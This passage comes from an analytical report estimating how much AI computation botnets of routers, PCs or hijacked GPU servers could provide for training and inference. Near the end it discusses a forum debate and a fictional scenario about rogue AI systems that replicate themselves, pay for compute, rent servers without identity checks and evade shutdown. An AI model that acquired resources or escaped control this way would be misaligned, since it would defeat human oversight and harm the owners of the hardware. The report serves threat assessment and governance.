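Pluralis removed the wait in its next run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 outside machines helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Each machine updated its own copy of its layers. After every 20 updates, the machines in a stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 updates. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of peak speed, that was 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model.

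The total was 3.08e22 FLOP, about 300 times below the EU threshold. Spread over 40 days, it equals the peak output of about nine H100s. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet throughput dropped noticeably only twice, which is impressive. However, several details make the result a poor guide to what a botnet could do.

- Pluralis required at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory, 200 megabits per second of download speed and latency of at most 80 milliseconds.
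- Only 55% of the machines had the consumer cards RTX 4090 or 5090. The rest had workstation or data-centre cards. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, which almost no home PC has, so many were probably rented servers.
- Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, along with four machines in each of the other five stages. The first and last alone held 30% of the combined peak speed, and all of Pluralis's machines together probably about half.
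- Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues write that the run was not decentralised and needed specific Pluralis nodes.

New machines also took about seven hours to become useful, or 500 updates of about 50 seconds each. The copy of the layers that a newcomer downloaded was already out of date, so for the first 400 updates it only absorbed the other machines' averages. For the last 100 it processed text, but its results didn't count. The outside machines stayed for about 3.4 days on average (calculated from the departures), so they lost less than a tenth of their time this way. A hijacked PC that goes offline after ten hours would lose most of its time.

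Above the 200-megabit minimum, faster connections made no difference to how much work a machine did. Latency seemed to matter more. Machines with the highest latency processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the lowest, though some of that gap comes from the hardware, because the low-latency group had many more data-centre cards.

A home upload speed of 60 megabits per second would probably be too slow. Avraham and colleagues estimated that each machine needed at least 113 megabits per second in each direction, nearly two-thirds of it for the averaging. Slower averaging would lower this requirement. In simulations at 50 and 100 megabits per second, more exchanges failed, although nearly all the data still arrived.

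Failed exchanges slow training when they become common. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging, and recovered once the failing machines were gone.

Pluralis also trained a reference model in a data centre, but for only 27,000 updates instead of 60,000. Over those updates, its training error was slightly lower than the internet-trained model's. Both models used the same restricted layers, so the comparison measures the effect of the unreliable network but not the effect of the restriction. A full test would compare the internet-trained model with an unrestricted model trained with the same computation.

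Outside Pluralis, *ResBM* (2026) proposes another model design for pipelines with slow links, and a separate team is building it into IOTA, a framework for training among participants who don't trust each other.

### Does a technical barrier remain?

In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to decentralised training. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this claim because decentralised training is its business. Long says that SWARM had already trained a model over slow links with about a twofold slowdown, and that even large models have layers small enough for consumer cards, since one layer of Llama 3 70B takes about 2 GB. He also argues that idle processors don't matter if the network as a whole is fast enough, and that Bitcoin shows a single protocol can attract far more hardware than any company owns.

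The evidence since then supports him on bandwidth, at least for models of about 8 billion parameters on well-connected machines with good cards. His point about memory is weaker. The 2 GB covers only the parameters in 16-bit form. Training in 32-bit form takes about eight times as much memory, and even when the optimiser state sits in main memory, as it did in Pluralis's run, the card still needs room for gradients and intermediate results. In the November Steam survey, only 2.3% of PCs had a 24 GB card. If 5% of infected PCs have a modern card and their memory sizes are distributed as in the survey, a million PCs include about 1,500 with 24 GB, and far fewer would also have 80 GB of main memory.

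Long proposes splitting the layers themselves for smaller devices. But machines that share a layer have to exchange results while computing it, and Ryabinin and colleagues calculated that at 500 megabits per second this becomes practical only for layers more than 65,000 numbers wide.

He also suggests that people could already train trillion-parameter models by making them very deep. At half a billion parameters per 8 GB card, that means a pipeline of 2,000 stages. If every result returns to a trainer and each message takes 50 milliseconds, messages for one batch take nearly seven minutes to pass forward and backward through the pipeline. Many batches can be in progress at once, so this delay alone wouldn't stop the run. But each of the 2,000 stages needs a working machine at all times, and in SWARM's simulations throughput fell as the number of stages rose from 4 to 32, even with machines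 moving between stages.

Bitcoin is a poor guide to botnets because its miners buy their equipment. Long points out that Folding@home's peak was about a hundredth of the computing power Meta planned to buy in a single year. Pluralis's 2026 run drew requests from a total of 612 internet addresses. Long's claim is best read as one about what is possible in principle. It doesn't show that millions of weak machines could do useful work together, and the calculations above suggest that the smallest ones couldn't.

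### A training run on 3 GB cards

To see how small memory affects a very large run, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, estimated how big a model someone could have trained in 2012 with the GTX 580, the 3 GB graphics card used to train the image-recognition model AlexNet that year. In their simulation, a three-month run could reach 1e26 FLOP with the cards still above 80% of their achievable speed. It would take 16 million cards and about $5 billion.

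The cards have a combined peak of about 2.6e19 FLOP/s, equal to some 26,000 H100s. The way the simulator divides the work among them shows the effect of the memory limit:

| Division of the work | Number |
|---|---|
| Cards sharing each layer | 512 |
| Pipeline stages | 32 |
| Cards holding one copy of the model | 16,384 |
| Copies training in parallel | 1,024 |

Training a single copy takes 16,384 cards working in step. The 512 cards that share a layer exchange data every time the layer runs, which works only because the simulation puts them in a cluster. Even the cluster's slower links carry about 4 gigabits per second each way, nearly 70 times the speed of a home upload. Home connections are too slow to split layers this way, so each card would have to hold whole layers. A 3 GB card can train one layer at most about 4,000 numbers wide.

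The exercise therefore shows that weak processors and small memories don't rule out a frontier-scale run when the network is good. It isn't evidence that a botnet could manage one, because a botnet would need more than 16 million cards online at once and has no such network.

### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

In reinforcement learning, most of the machines can avoid the heavy traffic. They download a copy of the model, write attempts at problems and send back the text. A machine that writes 20,000 tokens uploads about 80 KB. If it instead ran one stage of Pluralis's model on the same text, it would send forward about 400 MB of activations uncompressed, or 4 MB compressed. The machines also don't depend on each other, so one that disconnects loses only its own unfinished attempts.

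INTELLECT-2, the 800-node run described earlier, was still the largest decentralised run of this type in December 2025, according to Epoch AI. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, so the scattered machines did none of the pre-training. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Epoch AI expects that run to help make bigger decentralised ones possible, but Prime Intellect's choice suggests that a single cluster is still easier to use when a company can get one.

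Slow machines can take part too. Suppose the training machines publish a new version of the model every 20 minutes and accept attempts from versions up to five updates old. A machine then has 100 minutes to download the model and finish an attempt. An 8 GB graphics card generating 50 tokens a second needs about seven minutes for a 20,000-token attempt.

Sending out each new version is the main network load. A 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is 6 GB. If the machines pass copies to each other, each must upload about as much as it downloads, which takes 13 minutes at 60 megabits per second. That fits within the 20 minutes but uses two-thirds of the home's upload capacity. Publishing versions less often would reduce the load but slow the learning.

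Every machine that writes attempts still has to hold the whole model, unless the operator splits it across several machines, as Prime Intellect did in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data. At 4 bits per parameter, INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB card with room for the text. An 8 GB card or a TV box can hold only the model sizes it could run in ordinary inference.

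The training machines need much more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 12-billion-parameter model takes 192 GB, so training it needs a server with several data-centre GPUs. The server also limits how much the other machines can add. INTELLECT-2 used four times as much computation to write attempts as to train on them. At that ratio, an operator who handed all the writing to hijacked PCs would finish in about a fifth of the time the server would take alone. Once there were enough PCs to keep the server busy, adding more would not help.

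## Put the estimate together for three groups of machines

The estimates below apply every step of the calculation to three groups of machines. The first contains 3 million routers, cameras and TV boxes, about as many as US authorities reported for the four botnets they disrupted in March 2026. The second contains 1 million PCs, the upper figure for the Sality botnet at its peak. The third is hypothetical and contains 10,000 servers with eight data-centre GPUs each.

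The counts and online shares come from the section on counting machines. The memory, speeds and utilisation come from the section on processing power, the workloads from the section on demand, and the losses from distribution from the two sections on training. Where those sections gave no range, the low and high values are assumptions. The group sizes are also assumed, and the low and high values vary them by half because published counts are rarely more accurate than that.

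Two of the factors, the share of machines with enough memory and the efficiency of the distributed method, depend on the workload. The tables assume the easiest case, in which each machine holds a whole model and generates text alone. A discussion of training follows the tables.

The low column is the product of the six low values, and the high column is the product of the six high ones. All six are unlikely to err in the same direction, so the text also gives a narrower range that treats the errors as independent. That calculation takes the logarithm of each factor's ratio to its central value, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts back.

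### Three million routers, cameras and TV boxes

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 1.5 million | 3 million | 4.5 million |
| Share online at once | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share with enough memory for a 1-billion-parameter model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Peak speed per machine | 2e10 FLOP/s | 5e10 FLOP/s | 1e11 FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Efficiency, each machine working alone | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
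| **Usable speed** | 1.9e14 FLOP/s | 9.7e15 FLOP/s | 1.3e17 FLOP/s |
| **H100-equivalents** | 0.2 | 10 | 130 |

About two-thirds of the devices in those botnets were Android boxes, and some boxes don't have half a gigabyte free, so the central estimate is that 0.6 of the devices have enough memory. If the errors are independent, the range is about 2 to 30 H100-equivalents.

A data centre that runs H100s at half their peak speed would need about 20 of them to match the central estimate.

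A single botnet would supply less computation. Applying the same shares to the 700,000 devices that Krebs on Security reported for the Aisuru botnet gives about 2 H100-equivalents.

About 1.1 million boxes would be working at any moment. Running a 1-billion-parameter model at 5 tokens a second each, they would generate 4.9 million tokens a second after the 10% loss. If the operator wanted better text and split Gemma 4 26B across groups of 15 boxes, as in the Anthropic test, the same boxes would generate only about 28,000 tokens a second in total.

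### One million PCs

PCs with a modern graphics card do most of the arithmetic in this group, so the table follows those PCs alone.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Share online at once | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share with a modern card | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Peak speed per card | 2.5e13 FLOP/s | 5e13 FLOP/s | 1e14 FLOP/s |
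| Utilisation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Efficiency, each machine working alone | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Usable speed** | 5.3e15 FLOP/s | 2.3e17 FLOP/s | 3.6e18 FLOP/s |
| **H100-equivalents** | 5 | 225 | 3,600 |

The narrower range is about 45 to 770 H100-equivalents. The PCs without graphics cards add about 13 more to the central estimate, assuming half of them have enough free memory for an 8-billion-parameter model.

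FLOP/s overstates the cards' advantage for this workload. A card that generates 50 tokens a second with a 12-billion-parameter model performs only 1.2e12 FLOP/s, about an eighth of the speed in the central estimate, because it spends most of its time reading memory. It would have to process about eight requests at once to reach the estimated speed, and an 8 GB card has little room for their intermediate results.

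The two kinds of PC are much closer in the number of tokens they could generate. The 25,000 cards online would generate about 1.1 million tokens a second, and some 240,000 ordinary PCs, at 4 tokens a second each, would generate about 0.9 million with a somewhat smaller model. An estimate for text generation therefore has to include PCs without cards, although an estimate for training can leave them out.

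### Ten thousand servers with data-centre GPUs

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Share online at once | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Share with enough memory | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Peak speed per server | 2e15 FLOP/s | 8e15 FLOP/s | 1.8e16 FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency, each machine working alone | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
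| **Usable speed** | 1.4e17 FLOP/s | 1.4e19 FLOP/s | 1.4e20 FLOP/s |
| **H100-equivalents** | 140 | 13,700 | 135,000 |

The narrower range is about 1,400 to 44,000 H100-equivalents. The central estimate is about 1,400 times the estimate for the small devices, with 1/300 as many machines. Five or six of these servers would supply as much usable computation as all 3 million routers, cameras and TV boxes.

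Utilisation is uncertain because the owners bought the GPUs to use them, and the operator gets only the capacity they leave idle. The high value is the utilisation a company gets when it has the hardware to itself.

No botnet described in the earlier sections resembles this group, and the advertisement that Morag analysed is not evidence that one exists. The closest measured population is the roughly 23,000 servers running language models open to the internet, many of which probably had no data-centre GPU. If one in ten had eight such GPUs, there would be 2,300 such servers, less than a quarter of the hypothetical group.

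The value of the hardware is another reason to doubt that an operator could hold 10,000 of these servers for long, because companies usually notice when someone else is using GPUs this expensive. At $5–8 an hour for two H100s, renting the servers would cost $5–8 million a day. Buying the chips at the price implied by Rahman's cost model would cost about $4.6 billion.

### What each group could run or train

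The efficiency factor should be much lower for training than for independent text generation, and zero for the small devices. A TV box with 1 GB of free memory can train only about 60 million parameters by itself. An operator also couldn't give each box one layer of Pluralis's 2026 model, because a single layer takes more than 1 GB to train.

For the PCs, 0.05 is a reasonable central value, and it combines three losses:

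- Groups of about 25 cards could each hold a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model. The 25,000 cards online would hold about 1,000 copies, and by Epoch AI's rule 1,000 copies do about a quarter of the useful work of one undivided cluster.
- Pluralis got 63% of the throughput of an H100 cluster per unit of peak speed.
- A PC that stays online for ten hours and needs seven to become useful contributes for 30% of its time.

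The result is about 12 H100-equivalents, or 1.1e23 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than three times the computation in Pluralis's run. Nobody has shown that 8 GB cards on home connections can train this way, so the efficiency could be zero.

For the servers, 0.05 is the combined efficiency that Rahman's simulator gives for 625 nodes with twice the computing power. That is probably too high for this group, which would form about 3,800 such nodes. It also assumes that servers in the same building work together on a larger model. A server working alone can train a model with about 40 billion parameters, for which the optimal amount of training is only 1.9e23 FLOP under the Chinchilla scaling law. The group could supply that in about a day, and further training would improve the model less and less.

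At this efficiency, the servers would perform 1.3e26 FLOP in 100 days and produce a model about as good as one trained with 6.6e24 FLOP in a data centre, which is roughly twice DeepSeek v3's total. The EU and California legal thresholds count operations performed, so this run would exceed both, even though a data centre could train an equally good model while staying below them.

The next table applies these speeds to the workloads from the section on demand.

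| Workload | 3 million small devices | 1 million PCs | 10,000 GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pre-training (Grok 4) | No | No | No, about 21 years |
| Mid-sized pre-training (72 billion parameters) | No | About 15 months, if the method works at all | About a week |
| Reinforcement learning (32 billion parameters) | No | Can write answers, mostly with smaller models | Yes |
| Fine-tuning (8 billion parameters) | No | Yes, on one PC with a card | Yes, on one server |
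| Inference, 1.05 trillion parameters | No, 26 seconds or more per token | Only for work that can wait, over 4 seconds per token | Yes, one copy per server |
| Inference, 8 billion parameters | Only when split over about five boxes | Yes | Yes |

The times for the trillion-parameter model include only the delay from sending messages between machines. One copy of the model needs 525 boxes with 1 GB free or 88 cards with 6 GB free, and each message from one machine to the next takes 50 milliseconds.

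In reinforcement learning, the training server would limit how much the PCs could contribute. With a 12-billion-parameter model, their cards could generate 100 billion tokens of answers in about 25 hours, but training on them would take a server with eight H100s three weeks.

A single gaming PC could fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model in less than six days if the operator trained only a small set of additional parameters. The job is too small to be worth splitting across several PCs, so more PCs would only let the operator fine-tune more models.

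### Which factor matters most

The table shows how many times larger each result becomes when one factor moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay the same.

| Factor | Small devices | PCs | GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share online at once | 3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Share with enough memory or a modern card | 2.7 | **5** | 2 |
| Peak speed per machine | **5** | 4 | 9 |
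| Utilisation | 4 | 3 | **10** |
| Efficiency, working alone | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Efficiency in training (0.01 to 0.2) | – | 20 | 20 |

The most important factor for PCs is the share with a modern graphics card, and for servers it is how much of the GPUs' time the owners leave free. In training, the efficiency of the distributed method matters more than any other factor, and nobody has measured it for more than a few dozen copies of a model. News reports usually give the number of machines, which isn't the most important factor for any group.

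Peak speed is the most important uncertainty for the small devices, but resolving it wouldn't change the conclusion. Even with every factor at its high value, 4.5 million devices would supply only 130 H100-equivalents, and they would have too little memory for all but the smallest models.

Investigators who can examine only a few hundred infected PCs would learn more about a botnet's capacity by recording which graphics cards those PCs have than by refining the count of infected PCs. If 20 PCs in a sample of 400 have modern cards, the share with modern cards is roughly 3% to 7%, a range about half as wide as the assumed 2% to 10%.

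### Work backwards from a frontier data centre

A quick way to check any claim that a botnet rivals a frontier data centre is to calculate how many devices it would need. Epoch AI's figure for such a site is 3e20 effective FLOP/s. A gaming PC with a peak of 1e13 FLOP/s and 30% utilisation delivers 3e12 FLOP/s, so matching the site would take 100 million gaming PCs online at once.

That estimate excludes any loss from distributing the work. Epoch AI's rule for that loss would raise the requirement to about 9 billion PCs, more than one per person on Earth. The rule comes from experiments with a handful of nodes, so the 9 billion figure is mainly a reason not to expect such a network to train one model efficiently.

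A peak of 1e13 is low for a modern card. With the values used for the PC group above, 5e13 and 20%, the requirement falls to 30 million cards online. But if only one infected PC in 20 has a modern card and half of those PCs are online, the operator would have to infect 1.2 billion PCs. Anderson put the world's stock of consumer computers at 2 billion.

The other classes of machine give:

- 30 billion TV boxes at 1e10 FLOP/s each
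- 5 billion office PCs at 6e10 FLOP/s each
- 75,000 servers with eight H100s each, if the operator had them to itself

Matching Meta's larger Prometheus site would take about two and a half times as many machines as each figure above.

### How common errors change the answer

The next table starts from the central estimates and makes one mistake at a time. The results are in H100-equivalents.

| Error | Small devices | PCs | GPU servers |
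|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 225 | 13,700 |
| Counting a month of internet addresses as machines (5 times too many) | 50 | 1,100 | 68,000 |
| Counting a year of infections as current machines (13 times too many) | 130 | 2,900 | 178,000 |
| Using peak speed | 50 | 1,100 | 55,000 |
| Ignoring memory or the share with cards | 16 | 4,500 | 17,000 |

The factor of 13 assumes that machines stay infected for 30 days on average. The factor of 5 for addresses comes from home connections. Servers usually keep the same address for much longer, so the mistake would matter less for them.

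It is easy to make several errors at once without noticing. Multiplying a million PCs by 5e13 FLOP/s gives 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than 200 times the central estimate, but this assumes that every PC has a modern card, never switches off and runs at full speed. If the million was a count of addresses collected over a month, the answer is more than 1,000 times too high.

Schneier (2007), in *Gathering "Storm" Superworm Poses Grave Threat to PC Nets*, cited estimates that the Storm botnet had infected between 1 million and 50 million computers. Storm's machines found each other through a file-sharing network. Researchers who mapped that network recorded 1.8 million addresses in October 2007, but over that autumn and winter they never saw more than about 80,000 participants online at once, and some of those were ordinary file-sharers.

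A PC of that time with a 2.8 GHz processor had a peak speed of about 1.1e10 FLOP/s, at four operations per cycle. The two figures for the botnet's size are 80,000 and 50 million PCs. At that speed, 80,000 PCs come to 9e14 FLOP/s, a little less than one H100, and 50 million come to 560 H100s.

### Published estimates

No published estimate appears to cover every step from a botnet's infected devices to usable AI capacity. Kryś and colleagues say that a precise estimate of the computing power that could be pooled from consumer GPUs and small data centres would help the debate about governing AI, but they leave that work to others.

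The 2007 comparison of Storm with BlueGene/L was an early attempt at this kind of estimate, but it covered only processors and memory. When a reader objected that a grid of loosely connected computers was a fairer comparison than a supercomputer, Gutmann agreed. He said his LINPACK remark was meant to make that point, and that Storm would still be hard to beat at jobs malware authors might want, such as precomputing tables for breaking the encryption on mobile phone calls. That job splits into independent pieces, as text generation with small models does, so his reply fits the results above better than his original post does.

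The closest recent attempt extrapolates from 15 TV boxes to a botnet the size of Kimwolf, but it covers only one model and one type of device.

#### Epoch AI's forecast for willing participants

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in decentralised training runs, which rely on willing participants, has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while frontier training has grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will hold, because the networks would run out of participants' hardware first.

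To find that limit, it compares the networks with two projects that reached a very large scale:

- Folding@home's peak of 2.43e18 FLOP/s would supply about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation.
- Bitcoin's miners had equipment that would cost about $30 billion to replace. That figure multiplies the network's speed, 943 exahashes (billion billion hashes) per second, by a mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash. Spent on AI hardware, the same money would buy roughly a gigawatt-scale site, which could train a model with 3e27 FLOP.

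Epoch AI concludes from these that today's largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would allow training runs 50 to 5,000 times as large as the biggest so far. The growth could continue for three to six years.

The lower end depends heavily on the starting point. Dividing Folding@home's peak by 30 gives a network of about 8e16 FLOP/s. But the article puts Covenant AI's network at 9e17 FLOP/s, which could grow less than threefold before reaching that peak. At the native speeds from the section on processing power, Folding@home would also supply only 5e24 to 1e25 FLOP in 100 days, a quarter to a half of the article's figure.

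The hijacked PCs in the central estimate supply 2.3e17 FLOP/s for independent work, about two-fifths of Folding@home's total at the deliberately low native speeds. For training, they supply 1.2e16 FLOP/s, about a seventh of the 8e16 FLOP/s that the 30-fold figure implies for today's decentralised training networks, so a million infected PCs would be a small network of this kind.

Of the three groups, the GPU servers are the closest equivalent to Bitcoin's $30 billion of equipment. They are worth perhaps $4.6 billion, and an operator would have to take them from their owners.

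#### The forum debate on self-replicating AI

The 2024 forum post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* argues that people underrate the danger of AI systems that copy themselves, pay for their own computing and adapt to avoid removal. Commenters disagreed about how much hardware such systems could get.

One participant wrote that rogue AIs might well have more computing power than AI companies, particularly if the companies obeyed the law and the AIs stole whatever they could hack into, possibly more than 90% of the internet. Another expected them to have far less than the leading companies, because they would have to operate at the edge of society while people tried to find them and shut them down, and he thought larger operations would be easier to detect. A third argued that they would be hard to eliminate, since nobody tracks most gaming cards and many companies rent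 out H100s with few identity checks, but he said he wasn't claiming they could take 5% or more of all GPUs.

Five per cent of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents is 800,000, which together have ten times the peak speed of the 10,000 hypothetical servers. Most devices connected to the internet are weak, so taking over 90% of them would supply less computation than that share suggests. Suppose an AI controlled 90% of the world's 2 billion consumer computers, 9% of them had a modern graphics card, half were online and the cards reached 20% of their peak speed. The AI would have about 8e20 FLOP/s. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which deliver about the same at half their peak speed.

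So an AI that took over nearly every home computer would roughly match one AI company for work that splits into independent pieces, but would be far behind in training. To have more computing power than all the AI companies together, it would have to take over the data centres too. An estimate of capacity can't settle whether it could break into those well-defended systems and keep control of them.

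An AI that can rent machines also depends less on hijacking to replicate itself. One participant said he had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. Their combined peak is 24 H100-equivalents, more than twice the usable speed of the 3 million small devices. An AI that could earn or steal money might find renting much easier than running a botnet, so the estimates above aren't an upper limit on the computation it could gather.

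Another commenter estimated whether such an operation could run a frontier-sized model on scattered hardware. He assumed 10 trillion parameters, a quarter of them active for each token, spread over 20 servers with eight H100s each. If each server had a connection of 1 gigabyte per second, the network could carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, the servers would run at about 20–25% of their peak. He considered this borderline but probably workable. The 7,600 suitable servers online in the central estimate could hold 380 copies of such a model, if each had a connection that fast.

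The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, counts copies of an AI instead of chips. It has about 100,000 rogue copies running by November 2026 and a million in early 2027, most of them paying for their computing power with money they earn. The scenario predicts that the size of a human-level model will limit the population to a few million at most. If each copy needed two H100s, the hypothetical servers could hold about 30,000 copies, less than a third of the 100,000 in the scenario. They would hold fewer copies of the scenario's later model, which is very large.

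### What would change the estimate

Many new PCs and phones have a processor designed for AI. Suppose half of the million infected PCs had one that performs 4e13 8-bit operations per second, or about 2e13 in 16-bit arithmetic. Counting these processors would greatly raise the headline total, because the 250,000 of these PCs online at once would have a combined peak of 5e18 FLOP/s, four times that of all the graphics cards in the central estimate.

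Text generation would improve much less. The AI processor shares the main memory, as on the Arm board in the Gemma 4 test, so an office PC running an 8-billion-parameter model could go from about 4 tokens a second to at most 12, the limit set by memory bandwidth. Faster memory would matter more than faster arithmetic, so memory bandwidth is the first thing to check when updating this estimate.

Phones could add more than TV boxes. In Google's test, an Android device wrote 52 tokens a second. If an operator controlled a million phones that fast and used them only while they were charging, with a third charging at any time, they would write about 17 million tokens a second in total. That is more than three times the output of the 3 million small devices, and the phones would run a better model, though heat would probably slow them down.

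Better small models would make a botnet of the same size more valuable. The tenfold yearly fall in model size that *Small models, big threats* measured was an average over six tests, but the trend was similar on each one. The paper also reports that Meta's Llama models of every size have moved towards an average score of about 45%, close to the leaderboard's best of 52%. Small models may therefore have caught up on these tests partly because large ones had little room left to improve.

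Even so, a tenfold reduction would help the weakest machines most. A model that performed as well as Gemma 4 26B with 2.6 billion parameters would need 1.3 GB at 4 bits. If each TV box could hold it, the boxes would together generate nearly 1.9 million tokens a second, over 60 times as many as when 15 boxes share one copy. The boxes assumed here have only about 1 GB free, so the model would have to shrink a little further.
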